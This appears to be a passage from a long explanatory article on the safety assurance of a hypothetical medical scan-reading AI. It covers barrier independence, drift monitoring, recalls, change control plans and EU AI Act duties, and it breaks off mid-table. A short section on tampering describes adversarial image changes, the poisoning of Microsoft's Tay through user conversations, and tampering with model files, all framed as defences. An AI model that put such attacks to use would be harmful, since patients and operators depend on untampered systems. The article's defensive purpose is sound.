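Many safety arguments ultimately rely on a person taking over. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two well-known problems with this. People who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, and a person who does take over may misunderstand the situation.

The second problem contributed to the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. On earlier versions of the aircraft, cabin air came from the right engine, so the pilots concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. Several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left engine, but the pilots did not revise their first explanation. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died.

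A message such as "AI unavailable, please review" may not be enough. The scan aid should explain what has gone wrong and which results the fault affects. If the aid has analysed only half the images since 9 a.m., clinicians also need a list of the patients they have cleared since then. The best evidence comes from an exercise in which the fault occurs without warning during normal work. Observers can record how long clinicians take to notice the fault, whether they identify it correctly, and how many affected patients they find.

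### Why barriers cannot be assumed independent

The hospital now has several barriers, and their combined failure rate depends on how often they miss the same errors. Suppose that an automatic check and a clinician each miss 10% of the aid's dangerous errors. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss exactly the same errors, in which case the second barrier adds nothing. The correct calculation multiplies the first barrier's miss rate by the share of those missed errors that the second barrier also misses, rather than by the second barrier's overall miss rate.

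| Out of 1,000 dangerous errors | The check misses | Of these, the clinician also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 100 | 10% | 10 (1%) |
| Partly related misses | 100 | 50% | 50 (5%) |
| Identical misses | 100 | 100% | 100 (10%) |

The clinician misses 10% of all errors in every row, so testing each barrier separately cannot show which row applies. Testers have to give both barriers the same errors and count how many get past both.

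Misses can be related for many reasons. The check and the aid may have learned from similar scans or run on the same server. Some cases, such as a faint tumour behind a rib, are hard for everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers seem to keep finding new unusual cases, however many they collect. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi. Two systems built by different teams could both be unprepared for that.

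Testing barriers together can confirm modest reliability targets. A thousand test errors would easily distinguish a combined miss rate of 1% from one of 5%. But suppose two barriers each fail once in 10,000 uses, and a safety case claims that both fail together only once in 100 million. Confirming this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that nobody can validate full independence, although testing can support modest confidence in it. They still recommend different kinds of barriers, since combinations are generally more reliable than single systems. The safety case should not, however, claim the full reduction in risk that multiplying the failure rates would imply.

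### Security against tampering

Deliberate attacks make the barriers even less likely to fail independently, because an attacker can look for inputs that defeat all of them at once. Attackers can target the input, the training data or the model itself.

An attack on the input changes an image too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. Researchers have done this with small stickers on real traffic signs. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods that guarantee resistance to such attacks have so far worked only for fairly simple systems. Simulated attacks on the scan aid can reveal some weaknesses but cannot rule out others.

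Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day a group of users had taught it to post racist messages. A hospital can largely prevent this kind of attack by using a model that does not learn from daily use. If developers later retrain the model on the hospital's scans, they need records of where each scan and label came from.

The manufacturer can protect the model itself by digitally signing its files, and the software can be set not to start if a signature does not match. Engineers can test this by altering a file. A signature does not protect against tampering with the training data before the model was signed, so the hospital also needs a safeguard for that data.

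It is hard to tell from public documents how well manufacturers do this. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that cybersecurity was mentioned for only 91 of 168 devices from 2024. That count does not show how many devices have working protection, because documents can mention protection that fails or omit protection that exists. Some of the detailed evidence is in manufacturers' files, including security assurance cases.

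### How long does it take to notice drift?

Drift can occur without an attacker or a broken part. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift. Continuing to measure the miss rate is a slow way to detect it.

The hospital reads 500 scans a day, of which about 5 show the disease. To recheck the 1% limit as carefully as before release, it needs about 300 diseased cases. Collecting them takes

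300 / 5 = 60 days,

even if the hospital learns every patient's true diagnosis at once. Suppose the miss rate jumps to 5% on the first day. Over the 60 days, the aid misses about 15 cases instead of 3. If clinicians catch 90% of these, one or two patients go undiagnosed. If they catch only half, it is seven or eight.

The hospital could detect a large rise in the miss rate sooner by raising an alarm whenever the aid misses at least three of 60 diseased cases, which take 12 days to collect. This rule would detect a rise to 10% about 95% of the time, but a rise to 5% only about 58% of the time. If the miss rate stayed at 1%, about 2% of the 12-day periods would still produce a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about half. A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

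In practice, the true diagnosis arrives late, especially in the most important cases. When the aid marks a scan as suspicious, further tests usually confirm or rule out a tumour within weeks. When both the aid and the clinician miss a tumour, the hospital may not find out until the patient returns with symptoms.

Hospitals can look for misses by having experts reread a random sample of scans. A clinician in Macrae's study suggested checking 10% of images indefinitely. For the scan aid, that is 50 scans a day, with one diseased case every two days. If these were the only scans with a confirmed diagnosis, collecting 300 diseased cases would take 600 days. Rereading matters even more if no clinician looks at the scans that the AI labels normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits of radiologists' reports are then no longer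 possible, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those scans.

Other signals are faster but less direct. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which staff define a normal range for a measurement and investigate values outside it. If the aid usually marks about 25 scans a day as suspicious and suddenly marks 80, the hospital will know the same day and can look for a faulty scanner or a bad update. But if the aid's miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, it marks only one fewer diseased scan every five days, which is too small a change to distinguish from normal variation. The hospital therefore still needs confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the aid meets its limit.

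Many hospitals do much less than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), monitoring often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that even the well-resourced Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. They found few published accounts of practical experience, so it is hard to say how much marketed products drift.

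### Incident reporting and withdrawal from use

Recalls provide more data, although they measure something different. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it. Two studies matched lists of authorised AI devices to recall records:

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
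| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Common problems | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 recalls) | Use of the device, software and output |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) also found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which supports careful testing before release. But a recall soon after clearance is more likely to reflect an original defect than gradual drift.

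*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched for 43 recalled devices in an American database of incident reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching entry for 22 of them. Incident reports are therefore an unreliable early warning, and a product without reports may still be unsafe. Some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, because 29 of the 43 devices combined software with hardware.

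Aviation has a stronger reporting system, in which airlines report incidents promptly and investigators look for causes. The US regulator can then order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The model assumes that people notice the faults, which is harder with a missed tumour than with an engine failure.

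A hospital must also be able to stop using a product without waiting for a recall. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends that monitoring have a named owner and "stop rules", which specify in advance when to switch the AI off. For the scan aid, one rule could be to switch it off after three misses in 60 diseased cases. The owner must be able to apply the rule at night and at weekends, and must then arrange for clinicians to reread recent scans. The hospital can test these steps in the same drill as the fallback. Manufacturers and hospitals may also have legal duties to monitor products and report incidents.

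### Updates and predetermined change control plans

The cure for drift is often an update, but an update can introduce new faults. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain permission for certain changes in advance. The current rules are in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan is optional and has three parts:

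1. *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. For the scan aid, this could be retraining on new scans from the two named scanner models.
2. *Modification protocol.* It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The scan aid might have to miss no more than one of 473 new diseased cases and do no worse than before in any patient group.
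3. *Impact assessment.* It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the guidance's examples. A plan could allow a tool for examining skin lesions to work with more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but it could not allow the manufacturer to offer a tool meant for clinicians directly to patients. The protocol should also include monitoring after the update and criteria for returning to the old version.

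IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes the same three parts. It also calls for a mechanism that blocks any change that fails its acceptance criteria. The document is not binding, and some countries do not accept predetermined change control plans.

One device updated in this way is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) as the original. The developers made sure that no patient's data was in both the training and test sets, and checked that the device performed no worse than before for any subgroup. Such plans are still uncommon; only 28 of the 168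 devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* had one.

These plans work well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and control. They help less if the scan aid depends on a general-purpose model that its supplier updates without notice. Each update also needs fresh test cases, for the same reason that developers should not try many models on one test set. At 5 diseased cases a day, one hospital would take about three months to collect 473 of them.

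The FDA's wider guidance, on managing AI devices throughout their life, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

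### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case written before release can go out of date without anyone noticing. A dynamic safety case links some of its claims to live measurements, so that a bad reading prompts someone to reconsider the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call these measurements safety performance indicators, and engineers can use them to find problems before anyone is hurt. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

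For the scan aid, the links could look like this:

| Claim | Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid receives only the kinds of scan it was tested on | Scanner model and software version | Any unlisted version | The aid refuses the scan and a clinician reads it |
| The AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases | Confirmed diagnoses | Three misses in 60 diseased cases | The hospital stops using the aid and rereads recent scans |
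| Clinicians catch 90% of the AI's misses | Old missed scans mixed into normal work | Clinicians catch fewer than 40 of 50 | The hospital reviews workload and training |
| Every result arrives within ten minutes | Delivery times | Any late result | An alarm sounds and a clinician reads the scan |

The first and last measurements are immediate, while the other two can lag by weeks or months, so a display that shows all four in green could mislead. The display should include the date and number of cases behind each reading, and a claim without recent data should count as unsupported.

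There is little evidence yet that this approach prevents harm. Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *The HALO Model*, propose a similar cycle for hospitals, in which continuous monitoring leads to decisions to retrain, change or withdraw a model. They developed it from existing theory and illustrated it with software that detects infections after surgery, but did not test whether it made patients safer.

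With dynamic cases, people may also be tempted to adjust a number when the argument itself is wrong. Suppose the aid's miss rate stays at 1%, but more patients than expected have undiagnosed tumours. Lowering the confidence score for the top claim would not help much. Someone has to find the mistake in the reasoning, which might be the assumption that clinicians catch 90% of the AI's misses, and rewrite that part of the case.

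## What does the legal layer check?

In the legal layer, assessors check whether the product and the organisations responsible for it meet the legal requirements. In the EU, for example, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sets out detailed duties for high-risk AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. For the scan aid, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital.

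### Which systems are high-risk?

Article 6, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, gives two routes to high-risk status:

- *Products.* The AI is a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.
- *Uses.* The AI is meant for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing emergency calls.

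The scan aid takes the product route, because software that informs diagnoses is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). As Khan and Saeed explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), such software is at least class IIa under the MDR. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess devices in all three classes, so the aid is high-risk whichever class applies.

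A system on the list of uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task. Software that puts CVs into a common format could qualify for this exception, but software that ranks the applicants probably could not. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exception has to write down its reasons before selling the system. The exception does not apply to the product route, so the scan aid's manufacturer cannot use it.

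In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, AI that chooses the floor where an empty lift waits would normally be excluded, but AI that stops the lift's doors from closing on someone would still be a safety component.

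Many borderline cases remain. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared only in May. The consultation ran until 23 June, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding, but advises companies to use the draft in their planning.

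### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of system | Examples | Rules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | Ranking job applicants, identifying people by their faces | The AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
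| Products in Section A of Annex I | Medical devices, lifts, toys | The AI Act's high-risk duties, as part of the product's own assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Section B | Industrial robots | AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Other products in Section B | Cars, aircraft | The sector's own laws, which have to take the AI Act's requirements into account | Depends on those laws |

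Some medical software, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients, is on both lists. Its manufacturer must follow the medical device procedure, but the amended Act does not expressly settle which date applies. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

Older systems get a long grace period. If the first copy of a scan aid is lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The scan aid is a medical device, so the MDR still applies to it during the grace period.

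### What do Articles 9 to 17 require?

The table lists the main duties and evidence that could satisfy them for the scan aid. Much of this evidence already exists in the other layers.

| Article | Duty | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Find and reduce risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Hazard analysis, reasons for the 1% limit, a test plan written before the tests |
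| 10: Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors and gaps as possible | Records of data sources, checks of the labels, results for each patient group |
| 11: Technical documentation | Show authorities how the system meets the requirements | A file that links each requirement to its evidence |
| 12: Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Sample logs with the software version, the result and any correction by a clinician |
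| 13: Transparency | Tell users what the system can and cannot do | Instructions that name the two scanner models and the known weaknesses |
| 14: Human oversight | Enable people to understand, monitor, overrule and stop the system | A study of how many of the aid's misses clinicians catch |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable level of each throughout the system's life | Test results from at least 299 diseased cases, fault tests, simulated attacks |
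| 17: Quality management | Have written procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents | The procedures, and records that staff follow them |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a safety case. The provider has to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. It must reduce risks in nearly the order that ISO/IEC recommend, starting with the design, and must train users where appropriate. It must choose its measurements and thresholds before it tests. A manufacturer that tested the scan aid and then set the limit at whatever miss rate it found would break this rule. But the Act gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate, and it does not require a structured argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion.

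Under Article 10, the data must suit the place where people will use the system. A scan aid trained only on patients from one country might therefore need more data before hospitals elsewhere in the EU could use it. To check the aid for bias, such as missing more tumours in some ethnic groups, the manufacturer may need to know patients' ethnicity, which is sensitive information that data protection law normally restricts. The amended Act allows the manufacturer to use this information only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The manufacturer must also protect the information and delete it when the work is done.

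Organisations can promise human oversight more easily than they can prove it. The law firm DLA Piper notes that, under Article 14, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A line in the manual would be weak evidence that they do. The firm recommends that organisations record how often people overrule a system and look for patterns. For example, a clinician who has not disagreed with the scan aid in a year may no longer be checking its output.

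Article 15 requires the manufacturer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to faults, and resist attacks such as tampering with the training data. Because the required level is only "appropriate", two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same test results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

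If the manufacturer builds the scan aid on a general-purpose model, it takes on all these duties because it has given the model a medical purpose. It also needs information only the model's supplier has. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide, and authorities can fine them if they do not. This applies even to general-purpose models with open-source licences. Khan and Saeed warn that a manufacturer may still be unable to force a supplier outside the EU to cooperate, and advise making the documentation a condition of purchase.

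### How does conformity assessment work?

A provider has to complete a conformity assessment before it puts the system on the market. Article 43, as amended, provides three procedures:

- *Biometric systems.* The provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- *Other uses in Annex III.* The provider assesses its own system.
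- *Products in Section A of Annex I.* The provider follows the product's existing procedure, which now also covers the AI requirements.

Software that ranks job applicants can therefore reach the market without any outside assessment, while the scan aid cannot.

Annex VII sets out what a notified body can examine, and most of it also applies to medical devices. The body first assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data, so it could check whether scans of one patient appear in both. It can ask for more tests, and if the provider's tests are not good enough, the body must run its own. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has tried every other reasonable way to check the system. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain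 the model before applying again. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits.

These powers are strong, but using them requires skilled staff. A notified body with long experience of hip implants may have few people who can spot a flawed test set. The amended Act lets bodies that already assess medical devices check the AI requirements too, if authorities have confirmed that they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

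Harmonised standards are meant to make the assessment more predictable. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. These standards are late, and Khan and Saeed still described them as in development in September 2026. According to VDE, a German engineering association, one draft, prEN 18285, would set out the stages of a conformity assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for how organisations manage AI, is not a substitute. It does not specify how to verify the Act's requirements, as Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025).

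A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the American change control plans. Khan and Saeed note that the Act does not specify how detailed the provider's plan must be. They would treat retraining as substantial if it changes clinically relevant performance figures in the documentation. On that reading, even an update that lowered the scan aid's miss rate could need a new assessment if the manufacturer had not planned for it.

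### What are the duties after sale?

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. For the scan aid, the plan could include the 10% rereading sample and the rule of three misses in 60 diseased cases. The evidence would be the dated readings and records of what staff did when a reading was bad.

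Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. For medical devices, this mainly concerns violations of fundamental rights, because the MDR already requires manufacturers to report serious injuries and deaths.

The hospital has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Staff rotas, training records and the logs can show whether it meets these duties. A hospital that used the aid on a third scanner model would breach the instructions, even if the manufacturer had met all of its own duties.

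### How does the AI Act fit with other product laws?

Most of the AI Act's duties extend work that medical device manufacturers already do under the MDR, including risk management, documentation and monitoring. Manufacturers can use one set of documents and one quality system for both laws. The duties on data, human oversight and logging add the most work. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people equally well, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. Manufacturers of medical AI therefore do not yet know exactly which duties will apply in 2028.

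Several laws can apply to the same data. Khan and Saeed describe how the European Health Data Space governs access to hospital records, while the General Data Protection Regulation determines whether a developer may process them. A data set could satisfy both and still fail Article 10 because it includes too few older patients. A developer also cannot use a data set without the legal right to do so, however good the data is.

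Locherer and colleagues proposed a single assurance argument for machinery. The European Parliament and Council have now moved machinery out of the AI Act's main procedure, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. This could reduce paperwork, but manufacturers cannot finish a legal argument until they see those requirements.

Product safety law applies before an accident and liability law after one. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts presume that it was defective. Courts do not presume the opposite when a product follows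 every rule, so a patient whose tumour the aid missed can still argue that a fully certified product was defective.

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law like the AI Act, so medical AI there goes through ordinary device regulation. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA asks for an assurance case mainly for infusion pumps. In Britain, organisations called approved bodies assess riskier devices. Unlike the AI Act, the National Health Service in England also requires the manufacturer and the hospital each to write a clinical safety case for health software.

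### Can the duties become concrete checks?

"Appropriate accuracy" and "effective oversight" are hard to check until someone turns them into specific tasks. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tried to do this for the whole Act. They grouped its duties under eleven requirements: the seven principles of an earlier EU ethics guideline, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They then split each requirement into smaller ones and searched standards, audit manuals and research papers for ways to verify them.

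Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. It also has one or more of four targets. The scan aid could have checks such as these:

| Target | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the team record where each scan came from? | Do the scans match the hospital's patients? |
| Model | Did the team document how it trained the model? | When the model is 90% confident, is it right 90% of the time? |
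| Processes | Is there a written plan for incidents? | Does the service keep running when engineers deliberately cause faults? |
| Final product | Can a clinician overrule the result? | Do simulated attacks change the result? |

This separation shows an assessor where evidence is missing. It also reveals a weakness in the framework. Five of its seven checks for robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One oversight check is to confirm that a person can take over from the AI at any time. The scan aid would pass even if clinicians caught only half of its misses, because the check covers only whether they can take over. Some of the tests have a similar problem. In one, the assessor examines whether the developers simulated attacks on the system, but there is no standard for how well the system must withstand them.

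Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a real high-risk AI system in the car industry. One application can show that the checks are usable, but not that two assessors would reach the same verdict or find more faults than they would without the framework. Applying the framework to cars also requires legal care, because AI that is a safety component of a car has to follow vehicle law rather than the AI Act's own procedure. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as complete and expect it to change as guidance and standards appear.

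### Compliance by design for medical AI

Khan and Saeed propose starting the legal work before the design is finished. Their framework has eight stages, and each produces a record that the next stages use. Their first example is a language model that assesses patients' symptoms and suggests where they should seek care.

| Stage | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the system | Statement of intended purpose | It advises individual patients, so it is probably a medical device and high-risk |
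| 2. Identify the laws | Map of duties and who has them | The organisation that gave the model its medical purpose becomes the provider |
| 3. Check the data | Data file | Records from four regional health systems include too few non-native speakers |
| 4. Measure performance | Report on performance and clinical evidence | How often it leaves out important facts or fails to pass on urgent cases |
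| 5. Plan human oversight | Oversight protocol | Patients know that they are talking to an AI and can reach a person |
| 6. Assess conformity | Index of all the evidence | One procedure covers the MDR and the AI Act |
| 7. Monitor use | Monitoring report | Invented facts and safety incidents |
| 8. Control changes | Change file | The supplier retrains the model, so the provider tests it again and can return to the old version |

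Linking the records keeps a problem found at one stage from being overlooked at others. For example, the shortage of non-native speakers appears at stage 3 but also goes into the plans for testing and monitoring. Many of the records can be indexes to files that the manufacturer already keeps for the MDR.

The same model could also draft letters from a doctor's notes. Khan and Saeed consider this an administrative tool and probably not a medical device, so it would mainly have to meet data protection and transparency rules. The legal requirements for the two products differ because their purposes differ.

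Khan and Saeed's second example is software that looks for signs of bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer calls it a workflow tool because a radiologist still reads every scan. Khan and Saeed argue that its classification should depend on what it foreseeably does in practice. If it misses a bleed, the patient may wait too long for treatment, so Khan and Saeed classify it as a high-risk medical device.

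That conclusion is sensible, but reaching it is not a hard test of the framework because, as they acknowledge, such products already count as medical devices in practice. They also support their reading with the Act's criterion of whether a system materially influences decisions. That criterion belongs to the exception for Annex III uses and does not define a medical device, so the argument about foreseeable use is stronger without it.

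Both examples are invented, and Khan and Saeed acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that people can complete the records, that independent assessors would classify the same product the same way, or that the framework improves compliance or patients' health. They propose giving a panel of experts a set of certified products and measuring how often the experts agree, how long they take and how many duties they find. Including products with known faults would also help, because assessors can all agree and still be wrong.

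### Is compliance evidence of safety?

There is a good argument that certification is evidence of safety. Under Article 9, a provider may sell a high-risk system only if it judges the residual risk acceptable, so a dangerous product should fail the legal assessment too. A notified body can examine the data and run its own tests. A manufacturer that cannot explain where its scans came from is also more likely to have missed a problem in them. Other things being equal, a hospital should trust a certified scan aid more than an uncertified one.

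It is hard to say how much the legal layer improves safety. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so there is no accident record for products that meet them. American recalls of AI devices show that legally authorised products can still be faulty, but not how many more faulty devices hospitals would have bought without the authorisation requirement.

Compliance also leaves out some risks, because Article 9 covers only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider has to consider that clinicians may trust the aid too much, but it doesn't control how many clinicians the hospital employs. If overworked staff start to catch fewer of the aid's misses, more patients go undiagnosed, even though the provider has met its legal obligations.

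Even for matters within the manufacturer's control, the assessment may check whether a document exists more closely than what it shows. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no questions for showing compliance, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A scan aid that performed badly in those tests could still get a "yes". Such lists help find gaps, but an assessor then has to read the test results.

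Equally safe products can also differ in legal status. Suppose two companies sell identical scan aids, one starting in July 2028 and the other in September. Only the second has to meet the AI Act's new duties immediately. Its patients may benefit if the extra checks reveal a fault, but the start date itself doesn't make either aid safer.

A safe product can still break the law. If the manufacturer moves and forgets to update the address on its declaration of conformity, the aid detects tumours as well as it did before. Missing logs are much more serious. The aid may work well today, but if a later update makes it skip half the images, nobody will be able to tell which patients to call back. The assessor should therefore ask what each missing record would have allowed someone to do.

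A hospital should ask for the evidence behind a certificate. The most useful evidence is probably the test results for each patient group, the list of known weaknesses and the conditions under which the manufacturer tested the aid. The hospital still has to find out for itself how many of the aid's misses its clinicians catch, because the manufacturer's certificate cannot cover that.

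## How do the results of the four layers combine into one decision?

The assessors of each layer rely on assumptions, many of them about other layers. For example, the limit of one missed case per 100,000 scans is based on the assumption that the AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases, which assessors can show only in the development layer. To combine the layers, someone has to match each assumption with a claim that supports it, and then decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to use the system.

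| Layer | What its assessors assume | Claim that has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases | Development: the AI met this limit in an independent test |
| Development | All scans come from the two named scanner models | Resilience: the aid refuses scans from other machines |
| Resilience | The manufacturer announces every update | Legal: the contract requires it to do so |
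| Legal | Clinicians can oversee the aid effectively | System: clinicians catch 90% of the AI's misses |

The assessment has a gap wherever an assumption has no matching claim, or only a loosely matching one. For example, if the developers measured the 1% at a specialist clinic, where tumours may be larger and easier to see, their result does not support the same figure for patients from family doctors.

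The links in the table form a circle, which is harmless because each link concerns a different fact. The circle would be a problem if the hospital excused the AI's mistakes because clinicians check every scan, and excused hurried checks because the AI rarely makes mistakes.

### Modular assurance cases

The manufacturer and the hospital each know only part of what the argument needs. In a modular assurance case, each organisation writes its own part and states what it guarantees and under what conditions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes this for robots and other machines that use AI. The proposal comes from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI.

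Under existing machine safety standards, engineers rate how much depends on a safety function, then look up suitable measures in a table. At the strictest level, the permitted failure rate is between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Adler and Klaes point out that learned models for common classification tasks usually make a mistake between once in 10 and once in 1,000 uses, even after developers apply many of the usual measures. Adding measures to the table would not close that gap, so they want manufacturers to argue that their particular combination of measures is enough.

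The top claim depends on who makes it. A supplier claims that its component has certain safety properties, a manufacturer claims that the whole machine is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an operator claims the same for the way it actually uses the machine. Suppose a supplier sells a component that detects whether a worker is in a robot's path, and guarantees a correct answer under certain conditions. Some of these conditions concern data from another component, whose supplier can guarantee them. Others are beyond any supplier's control. If the detector uses an infrared camera, it works only when the worker's body heat is visible, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear.

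The scan aid's manufacturer could similarly guarantee that the AI misses at most 1% of diseased cases, on three conditions: the patients are adults referred by family doctors, the scans come from the two named scanner models, and no images are missing. Software can check the last two conditions. The first works like the clothing rule, because the hospital has to make sure that staff don't use the aid for other patients.

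Modules that are sound separately may not fit together. SCSC warns that people easily overlook simple mismatches, such as different units of measurement. Products can also interfere with each other. If the scan aid and another program share a server, each may be fast enough alone but too slow when both are busy. SCSC therefore recommends a further argument about how the modules share resources.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A supplier could publish only its guarantees and conditions, but hiding the reasoning behind them makes mistakes harder to find because, as Adler and Klaes note, different organisations are good at finding different flaws. They also report that very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Their proposal drew on a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, which helped check whether it is practical but did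 not test whether it makes machines safer.

### The scan-reading example as one argument

The hospital's top claim is that the scan aid is acceptably safe for adults whom family doctors refer to it. "Acceptably safe" here means that at most 1 scan in 100,000 leads to an undiagnosed patient. A full case would also cover false alarms and delays. The results below are invented.

| Layer claim | Evidence | What it needs from other layers |
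|---|---|---|
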